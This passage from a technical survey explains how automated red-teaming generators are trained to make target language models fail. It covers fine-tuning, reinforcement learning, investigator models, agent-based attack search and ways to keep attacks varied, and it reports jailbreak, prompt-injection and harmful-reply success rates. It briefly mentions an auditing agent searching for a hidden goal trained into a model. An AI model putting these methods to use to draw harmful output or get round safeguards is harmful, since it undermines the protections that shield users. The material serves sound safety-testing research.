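Fine-tuning trains the generator on successful questions instead of putting them in its prompt. Perez and colleagues trained Gopher on 90% of the questions that had drawn offensive replies, keeping the rest for validation, and made only one pass through the data to preserve variety. Of the fine-tuned generator's questions, 8.7% drew offensive replies, barely more than with examples in the prompt, and the questions were less varied. The training itself needs no new queries to the target, but the tester must be able to change the generator's weights.

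The gain can be much larger if the tester repeats the process, each time sampling new questions from the updated generator and training on the ones that succeed. Write $p_0(x)$ for the probability that the original generator writes question $x$, and $s(x)$ for the probability that the judge then marks an error. The successful questions have a distribution proportional to $p_0(x)\,s(x)$. If fine-tuning reproduced that distribution perfectly, then after $k$ rounds the generator would write question $x$ with probability

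$$p_k(x) \propto p_0(x)\, s(x)^k.$$

Suppose a prompted model writes date questions of three types. Easy ones make up 90%, and the target fails 2% of them. Questions about leap days make up 9%, and the target fails 20% of them. The last 1% combine leap days with time zones, and the target fails 60% of those.

| Rounds of fine-tuning | Easy | Leap day | Leap day and time zone | Overall failure rate |
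|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 18% |
| 2 | 5% | 48% | 48% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 25% | 75% | 50% |

Real fine-tuning falls short of this ideal but moves in the same direction. Collecting 5,000 successes also takes fewer queries each time, about 119,000 before the first round, 28,000 before the second and 13,000 before the third.

Faulty questions that get past the judge multiply just as fast. Working in rounds lets the tester stop after each one, read a sample and remove the faulty questions before they spread. Reinforcement learning updates the generator after every batch, which leaves much less time for this.

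### Reinforcement learning in the original experiment

Fine-tuning on successes ignores the questions that failed to trip the target. Reinforcement learning uses them as well, by making the generator less likely to write similar ones. Perez and colleagues started from their fine-tuned generator. With $r$ again as the judge's probability that a reply is offensive, the reward was

$$R = -\log(1 - r).$$

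This is 0.7 when $r$ is 0.5, 2.3 when $r$ is 0.9, and 4.6 when $r$ is 0.99. The generator therefore still gains a lot by raising $r$, even when the judge already classifies the reply as offensive. An output without a question mark received a reward of −3.

Perez and colleagues used a policy-gradient method called advantage actor-critic, or A2C. Its baseline comes from a second network, $V$, which learns to predict the final reward from the words written so far. In its simplest form, the update follows

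$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(R - V(x_{<t})\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log G_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The difference $R - V$ is the *advantage*. If the network predicts 0.5 after "If you were" and the finished question earns 2.3, the next token has an advantage of 1.8, and the update makes it more likely in that position.

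The team combined this with a KL penalty, weighting the penalty by $\alpha$ and the A2C term by $1-\alpha$, and tried three values of $\alpha$. The table below compares all the methods with human-written questions. Its last column measures variety as the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

| Method | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Unique sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
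| Examples in the prompt | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Human-written | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

Slightly weakening the penalty tripled the failure rate, from 13.9% with the strongest penalty to 42.3% with the weakest. But with the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?", and the chatbot tended to answer by talking about spying on people. So the 42.3% mostly measures how the chatbot handles one question. The 13.9% is based on a much wider range of questions.

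The human-written questions came from the same collection of provocative conversations as the judge's training data. With the strongest penalty, the generator drew offensive replies slightly more often than the people did, and fewer of its questions were offensive. The generator had an advantage, though, because it had trained on this chatbot's replies, while the people had been writing for other chatbots. The two sets of questions also drew different offensive content. Of the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies that most often went with an offensive verdict, 37 never appeared in the human data.

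Perez and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. A generator inherits biases from its training text and may rarely ask about some topics or groups of people. A judge can miss a whole class of harm. If no question draws a bad reply, the tester has evidence of low risk only for the kind of question the generator asked.

### Group-relative updates

GRPO, the group-relative method now common for training generators, drops the second network and compares each reward with the others in its group. For rewards with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of question $i$ is

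$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple reward. A successful attempt earns 1, a well-formed but unsuccessful one earns 0, and an output with no usable attempt earns −0.2. If a group of eight outputs contains two successful attempts, five unsuccessful attempts and one unusable output, the mean reward is 0.225 and the standard deviation is 0.452.

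| Outcome | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target fails | 2 | 1 | +1.71 |
| Target answers correctly | 5 | 0 | −0.50 |
| No usable question | 1 | −0.2 | −0.94 |

Every token in a question gets that question's advantage. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, write out the full loss that training then minimises:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\min\!\big(\rho_{it}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{it},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i,t}\left(k_{it} - \log k_{it} - 1\right).$$

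Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $\rho_{it}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the generator wrote the question. The clipping matters when the trainer takes several steps on the same batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipped term stops raising the probability of a token in a successful question once that probability has risen by 20%. The second sum is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. In it, $k_{it}$ is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its current probability. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the trained model gives it 0.4, then $k_{it}$ is 0.25 and the token's penalty is 0.64. The penalty is zero if the two probabilities are equal.

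Dividing by $\sigma$ gives rare successes more weight. With rewards of 0 or 1, each success has an advantage of 1 when half the group succeeds, but a single success in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65. One faulty question that the judge wrongly accepts can therefore have a large effect on training.

A group of questions whose rewards are all equal gives the generator no training signal, and most groups are like this when the target model is strong. If the target fails 1% of the generator's questions and every other question earns 0, about 92% of groups of eight and 73% of groups of 32 contain no question that the target fails. This is one reason to start from a generator that has already had some fine-tuning.

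Another remedy is to reward something besides the target's failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues also had their judge, GPT-4.1, score the generator's text for coherence and for keeping to the assigned goal, so a group could be informative even when every attempt failed. They normalised each reward within the group before combining them, because otherwise the reward that varies more would dominate the total. A designer of test questions could use a soundness score in the same way. If soundness scores run from 0.8 to 0.9 and failures score 0 or 1, soundness has little effect on a simple sum.

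### What training adds to a prompted model

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared trained generators with the same models given only a prompt. The generator had to get harmful replies from GPT-4.1, and a classifier not used in training judged the final results. The figures below are for a generator with 14 billion parameters, on one of their two sets of goals.

| | One message | Up to five messages |
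|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 23.3% | 59.1% |
| Trained | 79.1% | 90.0% |

Letting the untrained model read the target's replies and try again more than doubled its success rate, without any change to its weights. A tester should probably try this before training a model. Removing the same model's refusals did not help. The version without them reached 52.5% over several messages, slightly below the ordinary version, so unwillingness to attack was not what limited the prompted model. Refusal did matter for a newer reasoning model, which scored zero with a single prompted message and 79.1% after training. Writing date or mathematics questions gives a model nothing to refuse, so a generator of such questions would gain less from training that overcomes refusal.

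Padmakumar and colleagues measured how well such training carries over to new goals. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to elicit a list of bad behaviours, each described in words. Its success rate on those behaviours rose from 33.9% to 85%. On behaviours it had not trained on, it improved from 20.9% to 29.4%, and the best of the other trained models reached 37.8%. Different judges scored the two sets, so the absolute rates are not comparable, but the gain was much smaller on the new behaviours. For some of them, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then fell.

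The training set contained 36,220 prompts, and the best results came after three passes through it. If each prompt produced eight attempts per pass, training would require about 870,000 queries to the target. That many queries would be easier to justify when the tester runs the target on their own machines.

### Investigator models

The generators described so far produce whatever makes the target fail. An *investigator model* receives a description of a particular behaviour and writes a prompt to elicit it from the target. The tester can train this model once and then use it for thousands of behaviours.

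Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an investigator model in stages. They first sent ordinary prompts to the target model and recorded its replies, then trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. Getting a reply to a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt for a given reply, so this method produces plenty of training data (a million pairs in one experiment).

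Next, the investigator wrote several prompts for each desired reply, and the team ranked them by how probable they made that reply. A method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trained the investigator on pairs of a better prompt $x^w$ and a worse one $x^l$. For a given desired reply, let $h(x)$ be the investigator's current probability of writing prompt $x$, divided by its probability at the start of the round. Training maximises

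$$\log S\big(\beta\,[\log h(x^w) - \log h(x^l)]\big),$$

where $S$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the investigator closer to where it started. The formula rewards the investigator for shifting probability from the worse prompt to the better one. Several rounds were necessary, but too many caused a sharp drop in performance. In a final stage, the team trained further investigators with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have written.

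In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained the investigator to make Llama-3.1-8B support 3,600 wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. The success rate was 85%, counting the best of 25 prompts for each wrong answer. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 7.4% per prompt would produce that result. Training on reversed pairs alone had reached 82%, so the later training added little. It added far more on harmful requests, which the target had learned to refuse. There, the first round of DPO raised the success rate from 42% to 98%.

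The false-statement result also relies on a weak judge, because the same Llama model served as both target and judge. In one success, the investigator wrote as someone who had just been bitten by a vampire and felt their blood changing. The target replied that vampire saliva contains an enzyme that alters DNA. The judge counted this as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, but the target may have been continuing a fictional story.

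Ranking prompts this way requires the probability that the target assigns to a given reply, which many commercial services do not provide. Researchers can instead train the investigator against an open model and try the resulting prompts on other models. On a set of 50 harmful requests, prompts developed against Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 98% with a larger Llama model, but on only 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The investigator can be small, since one with a billion parameters learned to defeat the 8-billion-parameter target.

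Transluce, a non-profit laboratory where several members of this team worked, then turned to behaviours too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher explains that such behaviours give reinforcement learning almost no reward to work with. The laboratory's answer, the propensity bound, uses a separate proposal model to sample replies and calculates a lower limit on how often the target would behave that way. A standard bound of this kind is

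$$\log \Pr(\text{behaviour}\mid x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $p$ is the target and $q$ is a proposal model that writes only replies showing the behaviour. Suppose there are two such replies, to which the target gives probabilities of one and four in a million, and the proposal model writes each half the time. The true rate is five in a million and the bound is four in a million. A tester would need about 200,000 ordinary samples to see the behaviour once. But if a new prompt makes both replies ten times as likely, the bound also rises tenfold, so the investigator gets a useful reward long before the behaviour appears in a normal sample.

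Transluce used the bound in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) to train investigators against open models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. According to *3b1b Talent*, the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown's page about organisations it works with, Transluce found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

### Searching without changing any weights

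An agent can also improve by keeping records. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two agents to look for harmful replies from a target model. The first searches recent research papers for attack methods, writes code for the promising ones and tests them on a small set of cases, revising any that succeed less than 30% of the time. The second chooses which methods to apply to each test case, using a record of similar past cases and of each method's success rate and cost, alone and in combination. Neither agent's weights change, and the system needs only text access to the target.

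On 240 harmful requests, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the next-best method. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded 28% of the time, twice the rate of the next-best method. On GPT-4o, Zhou and colleagues report 69% for AutoRedTeamer and 76% for AutoDAN-Turbo, though they describe AutoRedTeamer as the most successful method on every model they tried.

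The difference in the number of model calls is much larger. Against GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer needed 82 calls to set up and about 16 per test case, while AutoDAN-Turbo needed about 60,000 to set up and 6 per case. For 240 cases, the totals are roughly 3,900 calls for AutoRedTeamer and 61,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo. AutoDAN-Turbo uses fewer calls overall only after about 6,000 cases.

Agents can also get stuck. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that had to discover the hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. This approach also requires no training, although the agent had tools for looking inside the model as well as talking to it.

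A large training budget does not guarantee a better search. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page divert an AI agent from its task. It compares its attack method with two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, one of which made about 45,000 attempts during training. AutoDojo's method remained the strongest against eight defences, even when the trained attackers were given the full training budgets their developers published.

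### When training is worth the cost

The choice depends mainly on how often a prompted model already succeeds and how many failures the tester needs. Let $p_0$ be the failure rate with a prompted generator, $p_1$ the rate with a trained one, and $C$ the number of queries that training takes. To collect $n$ failures, prompting needs $n/p_0$ queries and training needs $C + n/p_1$. Training is cheaper when

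$$n > \frac{C}{1/p_0 - 1/p_1}.$$

Perez and colleagues' success rates were 3.7% for the prompted model and 13.9% for the trained one. If training takes 100,000 queries, it saves queries overall only when $n$, the number of failures wanted, exceeds about 5,000. A tester who wants 200 examples to read should prompt the model, which would take about 5,400 queries. For rarer failures, where a prompted model might succeed once in 100,000 attempts and a trained one 10% of the time, training saves queries by the second failure. Sometimes prompting finds nothing. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), generators trained by reinforcement learning found failures that thousands of attempts without it had missed.

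The formula overstates the value of training because it counts repeated failures as if each were new. By this measure, a generator that asks about invisibility thousands of times would appear well worth training. A tester who wants to know what kinds of error a target makes should count distinct kinds instead, and prompting, with or without examples, will then often be the better choice. Training makes more sense when the tester already has a particular failure in mind and wants to know whether any reasonable question can produce it.

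## Keeping the generator from repeating one kind of question

A generator rewarded only for the target's errors tends to settle on a few kinds of question that reliably cause them, like the questions about being invisible in Perez and colleagues' experiment. Researchers call this *collapse*. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, and a short calculation shows how much it helps.

### Why the best generator repeats itself

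Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting generator writes question $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the average reward for that question. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the maximum no shift of probability from one question to another can help. This requires $r(x) - \beta\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$ to have the same value for every question, which gives

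$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. The result is older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it back through control theory and statistical physics.

Suppose a generator writes two types of date question. At the start, 99% of its output is ordinary questions, which get an average reward of 0.05 because the target fails 5% of them. The other 1% combine leap days with time zones and get an average reward of 0.9.

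| | Start | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dates | 99% | 95% | 2% | 0.0004% |
| Leap day and time zone | 1% | 5% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| Overall failure rate | 6% | 9% | 88% | 90% |

Training multiplies the ratio of the second type to the first by $e^{0.85/\beta}$, where 0.85 is the difference in reward. That factor is 5.5 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 4,900 at $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ a little to find more errors can therefore change the generator a great deal.

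The penalty doesn't help with rare failures either. Suppose a third type of question starts at 0.01% of the output and also earns 0.9. Because the second and third types earn the same reward, the third stays a hundred times rarer than the second at every value of $\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when the penalty is weak or several answers earn equal rewards, the distribution that training aims for is often already collapsed, so better optimisation only brings the model closer to it.

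*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but its proof shows only that every option the starting model could produce keeps some probability. At $\beta = 0.05$, the ordinary questions in the example are about one in 244,000, so a tester who samples 10,000 questions will probably never see one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. Its remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. For test questions, someone would still have to decide what counts as one outcome. If every wording counts separately, a failure with a thousand possible wordings gets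 a thousand times the probability of a failure with one.

### Rewarding new questions

Another approach is to reward the generator for questions unlike its earlier ones. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out that neither the reward for errors nor the KL penalty encourages a generator to try something new. Even a generator that writes somewhat randomly can keep repeating a few kinds of question that worked before. They added an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in word choice, and two novelty rewards.

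The first novelty reward uses Self-BLEU, which measures how many of a question's short word sequences also appear in the generator's other questions. The second uses embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that a separate model produces from each question. Questions with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. A question gets a higher reward when both kinds of similarity to past questions are low, and this reward falls as the generator repeats the question.

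Hong and colleagues used a generator with only 137 million parameters to draw toxic replies from several models. In one task, it had to continue a truncated film review so that the target's next words were toxic. It found about as many toxic replies as a generator trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more varied. Against instruction-following models, it also found more toxic replies. Simpler fixes did worse, as no strength of KL penalty gave both high success and high diversity, making sampling more random helped only partly, and the entropy bonus alone did not improve Self-BLEU.

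The generator also found 196 prompts that led Llama 2, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies, to produce replies that the classifier labeled toxic. Some of these replies seem strange rather than toxic, so the classifier probably mislabeled them. It gave a 94% probability of being toxic to a reply that becoming a doctor was not feasible for a language model, and 51% to a reply that college football is not a real activity.

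Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *DiveR-CT* that the embedding reward also weakens as the history grows, because it compares each new question with all earlier ones. Suppose the history holds 10,000 questions and a new one has an average similarity of 0.2 to them. If the generator repeats that question 100 times, its average similarity rises only to about 0.208, so the hundredth copy looks almost as new as the first. Zhao and colleagues instead compared each question with only its 16 nearest neighbours, so after 16 copies the average similarity is 1 and further copies no longer count as new.

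They also stopped rewarding the generator for drawing ever more toxic replies from the target. Their generator maximises novelty while keeping the judge's average score above a threshold, such as 0.7. During training, a multiplier on the judge's score rises when the average is below the threshold and falls when it is above. This suits test questions because a tester rarely cares whether the target fails a question 83% or 96% of the time.

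At a success rate of about 87%, the Self-BLEU diversity of the successful prompts (higher is more varied) was 0.04 with ordinary reinforcement learning, 0.57 with Hong and colleagues' method and 0.75 with DiveR-CT. Lowering the threshold until the success rate was 49% raised DiveR-CT's figure to 0.84. A second classifier, not used in training, also confirmed more of DiveR-CT's successes. It rejected many of the successes from ordinary reinforcement learning, so some of those prompts had probably exploited quirks of the first classifier.

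### Choosing the goals first

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step method. A language model first produces a long and varied list of goals, each with its own test of success. Reinforcement learning then trains a generator to write a prompt that achieves whichever goal it receives. The variety comes from the list, because ordinary prompting is good at producing varied goals.

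The team, at OpenAI, added two rewards to keep the prompts varied. One pays the generator for staying close to an example prompt written for the goal. The other applies when the generator makes several attempts at the same goal and pays for each attempt that differs in style from the earlier ones. To measure style, the team removed from each embedding the directions that the goals themselves span, leaving $\phi_{\text{style}}$. The reward for attempt $T$ is then

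$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\,\cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big).$$

The generator's rewards were multiplied instead of added, so that it could not ignore one and rely on the others. In a test on GPT-4 Turbo, the generator had to elicit unsafe replies. Diversity was measured by embedding distance.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
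| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

However, the generators mostly failed to meet their goals. The success rates in the table come from a general safety classifier. By the goals' own tests, the single-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time and the versions with several attempts 3%. Beutel and colleagues calculated the success reward by averaging the results of the general classifier and the goal's own test, so a prompt that satisfied only the classifier still earned half of that reward.

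The idea worked better on prompt injection, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. Success rates ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 2% for prompting, and the attacks were nearly as diverse. A designer of test questions should therefore make the whole reward depend on the goal. If the goal is a question about converting units of area, a question about leap days should get no reward, even if the target gets it wrong. However, the generator will then rarely find a kind of failure that is missing from the list.

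### A trained questioner for images

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied novelty rewards to ordinary questions with right and wrong answers. The targets and the generator, called the questioner, were all vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. The questioner received one of 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and wrote two questions about it. The target answered, and a third, larger vision-language model, the verifier, acted as judge.

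The verifier first decided whether each question was valid, meaning grammatical, self-contained, dependent on the image and open to only one answer. It then decided whether the target's answer was correct. There were no reference answers, so the verifier had to work from the photograph. With $V = 1$ for a valid question and $C = 1$ for a correct answer, the reward was

$$R = \lambda_s\,(\delta_{\text{emb}} + \delta_{\text{prefix}})\,V\,(1 - C) \;-\; \lambda_p\,(1 - V),$$

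where $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_p$ are weights. The generator thus earned something only for a valid question that the target got wrong, and it paid a penalty for an invalid one. The size of the reward depended on two novelty terms. The first, $\delta_{\text{emb}}$, is 1 minus the question's similarity to the nearest question that the target had already failed *about the same image*. The second is

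$$\delta_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $n$ counts how often the question's first two tokens (such as "How many") had already appeared across the whole set of images.

With both weights at 1, a successful question earns $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$ if its similarity to its nearest neighbour is 0.7 and its opening has appeared four times before. An exact repeat whose opening has appeared 99 times before earns 0.01.

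Jain and colleagues compared this system with four methods that did not use reinforcement learning. The first prompted the untrained questioner. The second fine-tuned it on existing collections of hard questions. The third, expert iteration, was a five-round version of the repeated fine-tuning on successes described earlier. The fourth, ConMe, also used only prompting, but let the questioner see the target's first replies before writing its final questions. They also tried fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In the main comparison, the same 3-billion-parameter model served as both questioner and target, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, judged the results.

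| Method | Valid questions | Failure rate on valid questions | Variety of openings | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 83.7% | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.9% | 37.0% | 0.23 | 99 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 0.19 | 103 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 0.30 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 0.57 | 109 |

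The last column counts the skills the questions required, such as reading signs or comparing parts of an object. A model listed the skills each question required, a clustering program merged the lists, and the researchers dropped any skill required by 20 or fewer questions.

Reinforcement learning alone found errors on 47.6% of valid questions, compared with 39.9% for ConMe, the best of the four other methods. It still led against a stronger target with 8 billion parameters, but its rate fell to 29.4%, compared with 23.7% for expert iteration. With a larger questioner, those figures rose to 39.0% and 26.8%.

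The lead is real only to the extent that Gemini judges accurately. Five human annotators checked its verdict on each item, and they agreed with it on 80% of 2,000 judgements about validity and 75% of 1,200 judgements about errors. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement. But if people, like Gemini, accepted about 83% of the questions, chance alone would produce 72% agreement on validity. It would produce roughly 50% on errors, where about half of the verdicts go each way.

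Jain and colleagues report that the human study also supported the higher failure rate. Even so, a modest difference in the judge's accuracy could account for the whole gap. If the target was really right on 60% of both ConMe's questions and the trained generator's, the gap would appear if Gemini wrongly rejected 13 percentage points more of the correct answers for the trained generator. Such a difference is plausible because the trained generator's questions grew longer and more intricate. One example asks which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, but a photograph has no compass directions, and it is unclear what sort of answer would count as correct.

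### What happened without the diversity terms

Jain and colleagues also removed parts of the reward. The Vendi score in this table estimates how many completely different questions a set is equivalent to.

| Reward | Valid questions | Failure rate | Vendi score | Variety of openings | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity terms | 89.7% | 66.7% | 59.3 | 0.16 | 108 |
| Embedding term only | 87.2% | 56.5% | 68.5 | 0.19 | 118 |
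| Both diversity terms | 83.4% | 47.6% | 65.0 | 0.53 | 126 |
| Both, but no penalty for invalid questions | 75.8% | 47.5% | 63.3 | 0.56 | 123 |

Without the diversity terms, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the generator used only a few question templates, such as "How many...". Comparing generators by failure rate alone would have favored this one. The embedding term did little to prevent the repetition, probably because its memory covers only one image at a time. The generator could ask how many objects were in each photograph without losing any of that term's reward.

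The effect of the opening term depended on how many tokens it counted. When it counted only the first token, the generator swapped "What" for "How" and kept the same templates, with a failure rate of 64.0%. Counting two tokens prevented this. However, Jain and colleagues then measured the variety of openings by the first two words, which is nearly the same quantity they had rewarded, so the high scores on that measure are weak evidence of new kinds of failure. The share of valid questions also fell from 89.7% to 83.4% when both terms were in place.

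The skill counts give more independent evidence. Methods with reinforcement learning probed 11 skills that no other method did, and the average failure rate on those skills was about 50%. But they missed six skills that the other methods probed.

| Skill probed only by the other methods | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Matching images to captions | 37.4% |
| Recognising user interfaces | 35.9% |
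| Selecting by stated criteria | 27.8% |
| Recognising waveforms | 26.4% |
| Judging the health of an organism | 21.4% |
| Detecting clouds | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues suggest that these are mild weaknesses, and a generator that maximises errors would neglect skills where errors are scarce. But this explanation is doubtful for at least one skill, user interfaces. In a separate comparison across several targets, the trained generator did ask about interfaces, and the same 3-billion-parameter target failed 56.6% of those questions. The low figure in the table may mean only that the untrained generator's questions about interfaces were easy. Whether a skill appears on the list also seems to depend partly on how the program clusters the questions.

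### How a generator can satisfy each measure

Without diversity terms, the generator's templates collapsed, but the Vendi score and the number of skills would not have revealed this on their own. The variety of openings fell from 0.53 to 0.16, whereas the Vendi score fell only from 65.0 to 59.3, still above the untrained questioner's 56.3. The number of skills fell from 126 to 108, about the same as the untrained questioner's.

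Self-BLEU compares wording, so a generator can score well on it by paraphrasing the same question. For example, "How many days after 27 February 2024 is 2 March 2024?" shares few word sequences with a story about a parcel that leaves on the last Tuesday of February 2024 and arrives that Saturday, but both test whether the target model accounts for the leap day.

Embedding distance is small between many paraphrases, but it grows when the topic changes. The generator can therefore raise it by setting the same leap-day calculation in a hospital and then in a shipyard. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text to a prompt also raised measured diversity, so they introduced a length penalty. They also report that prompts from the novelty-reward method scored as fairly diverse but looked much the same to a human reader. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes a related problem in red-teaming,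 where embedding distance doesn't separate a prompt's harmful aim from the trick it uses. Prompts with different aims can then look diverse even if they all use the same trick.

The way researchers average the distances matters too. If half of a set consists of copies of one question and half of copies of an unrelated one, the average distance between two randomly drawn questions is 0.5, on a scale where a set of entirely unrelated questions scores 1. The Vendi score handles this case much better. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ questions, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and computes

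$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

For the set with two repeated questions, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the rest are zero, so the score is 2 however large the set is. But the similarities usually come from embeddings, so a generator can still raise the score by asking for the same calculation in different scenarios.

Optimising one diversity measure can also lower the others. When Zhao and colleagues went back to comparing each question with the whole history, the average embedding distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, because the reward was now based on that distance, but their other three diversity measures fell.

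Counting the different skills that questions require seems closer to what a tester needs, but a question can require a skill without testing it. To name the colour of the sign beside the third bicycle, a model has to count, locate an object and recognise a colour. If the target can't count, a generator can keep exploiting that weakness while varying the other skills, and each variation may raise the total. The total also tends to grow with the number of questions, since more skills pass the minimum of 20. Jain and colleagues found 78 skills with one question per image in training, 126 with two and 137 with four.

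### Later work on strategies

Novelty rewards and goal lists date from 2024, but collapse was still a problem in 2026. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained generators with GRPO and found that they settled on a narrow set of framings. They tried two newer methods for keeping word choice random. One slightly improved diversity but was hard to tune. The other stabilised the randomness but didn't change the dominant strategy, since a generator can vary its wording and still tell the same kind of story.

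In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked how the generator's prompts became less varied in three training runs where the target was also learning to resist. The generator wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava compared their average embedding distance with that of the untrained generator's prompts. By the end of training, this distance had fallen by 37% to 39%. The share of requests for which the first prompt succeeded rose from almost zero to between 58% and 85%. Fictional or hypothetical framing accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% late in training.

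An early check would have missed this loss, because in two of the runs the spread rose before it fell, in one case to 1.66 times its starting value. Some of the later loss may also come from length, since longer prompts tend to lie closer together and the prompts had grown longer. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. Few of the prompts were near-copies, so a duplicate filter would have removed at most about a fifth of them.

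In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava looked for the cause of this loss of diversity. Prompts resembling earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, and a reward based only on success reinforced them. Halving the learning rate made little difference. After 12 updates, the spread had fallen to 50% of its original value with a frozen target, compared with 89% when the target kept learning. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result fits the formula above. It also suggests that ordinary testing, where the target stays fixed, is prone to this loss of diversity.

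Several groups now reward new strategies instead of new wording. *PIPETTE* (2026), which concerns prompt injection, found that generators could satisfy existing diversity rewards by rephrasing a few strategies. Its method keeps a growing dictionary of strategies and rewards a prompt only if it succeeds and the dictionary does not already cover it. Without the success requirement, the generator could earn the reward by writing broken text. *CoFiBreak* rewards both a wider range of strategies and variation in content that does not depend on the harmful aim. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful detailed strategies as the best competing method. However, its list of strategies is fixed, so it cannot add new ones that appear during training.

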